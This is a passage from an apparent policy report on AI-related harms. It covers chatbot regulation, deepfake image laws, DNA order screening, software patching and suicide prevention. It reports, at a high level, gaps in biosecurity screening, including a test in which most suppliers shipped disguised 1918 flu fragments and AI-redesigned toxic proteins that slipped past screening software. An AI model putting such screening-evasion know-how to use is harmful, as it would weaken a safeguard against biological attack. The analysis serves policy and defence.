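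Britain's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot that searches the live internet or lets users share content, but generally not one that only writes its own replies. The UK government's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) acknowledges that chatbots posing similar risks can therefore be subject to different duties. For example, Ofcom could investigate X over Grok's images but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. A consultation on closing this gap runs until 26 January 2027, with regulations to follow later that year.

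### Laws on non-consensual sexual images

Laws on faked sexual images are better targeted, because almost nobody has a legitimate need to make one of a real person without consent. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

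Britain passed an Act with a similar 48-hour removal rule in April 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that the Act also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply tools for faking intimate images. The offence applies before any victim is harmed, whereas a removal rule applies only after someone has found the picture. A wider American bill would make platforms take down unauthorised AI likenesses in general. It had cleared a Senate committee by June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

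It is too early to say whether these laws have reduced the number of images. The IWF and the British removal service both counted more in the first half of 2026, but a new legal right to removal may lead more victims to report. Other users can also save a picture within minutes, long before the two-day deadline for removal. The main drawback is wrongful removal. A platform that faces a penalty for acting too slowly but none for removing lawful images will tend to delete lawful images that people complain about, which could include news photographs and satire.

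### Controls outside AI

Some measures work no matter what software a person used, including an open-weight model on a home computer, so they complement access limits well.

#### Screening DNA orders

A person who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA, which most laboratories buy from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. An AI system might improve the person's plan, but screening makes it harder to get the material needed to carry it out. Screening causes honest customers little trouble, since few of them order listed sequences and those who do can explain why.

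Companies screen orders unevenly, which weakens the safeguard. In an FBI-approved test in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 flu virus, and 36 of 38 companies shipped them. The fragments were harmless as supplied, but the result shows that screening at the time would not reliably have stopped a skilled buyer.

A Microsoft-led team reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that common screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Defenders found this weakness first and had time to fix it.

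Governments decide who must follow screening rules. American rules issued in 2024 required federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. Such rules would not cover a self-funded private group like Aum Shinrikyo. In May 2025 an executive order called for a revision with stronger enforcement. Requiring all suppliers to screen would cost them some money and delay some orders, but it would also protect careful companies from losing business to careless ones.

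#### Patching software

Fixing known weaknesses protects against both human attackers and AI agents. The WannaCry attack of 2017 disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts and forced them to cancel thousands of appointments, although Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier. The NCSC found that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks it saw in autumn 2026, which suggests that much of the benefit still comes from fixing known weaknesses.

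AI shortens the time organisations have to patch their software. Monthly updates were once prudent, but they look too slow after the browser experiment by Ament and colleagues. Updating quickly also carries risks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Organisations that patch faster also need to test updates and be able to reverse them, and small organisations will need money or shared staff to do both.

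#### Preventing suicide without controlling the chatbot

Restricting access to lethal means protects people in crisis even if a chatbot has responded to them badly. The pesticide bans described earlier saved lives without anyone having to know who was suicidal or what they had read. A country that still sells a highly lethal pesticide would probably prevent more deaths by banning it than by perfecting its rules on chatbots. A ban costs farmers money if the alternatives are more expensive or less effective.

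Every chatbot law depends on crisis services, because a referral achieves nothing if nobody answers the phone. The evidence is strongest for help that continues after the first contact. Stanley and colleagues (2018) compared usual care with a brief plan for coping with a crisis, followed by telephone calls, among 1,640 patients at American veterans' hospitals. Over six months, 3 per cent of patients who received the plan and calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3 per cent of the others. The researchers assigned the treatment by hospital and not at random, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the hospitals or their patients.

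The 2.3-point difference means that about 44 people would need to receive the plan and the calls to prevent one from showing suicidal behaviour, if the treatment caused the whole difference. This takes a lot of staff time but is a good result by the standards of suicide prevention. If chatbots begin to refer even a small share of the million or so users a week who show signs of suicidal planning, helplines will need many more responders, and none of the referral duties in the companion laws includes a provision for adding them.
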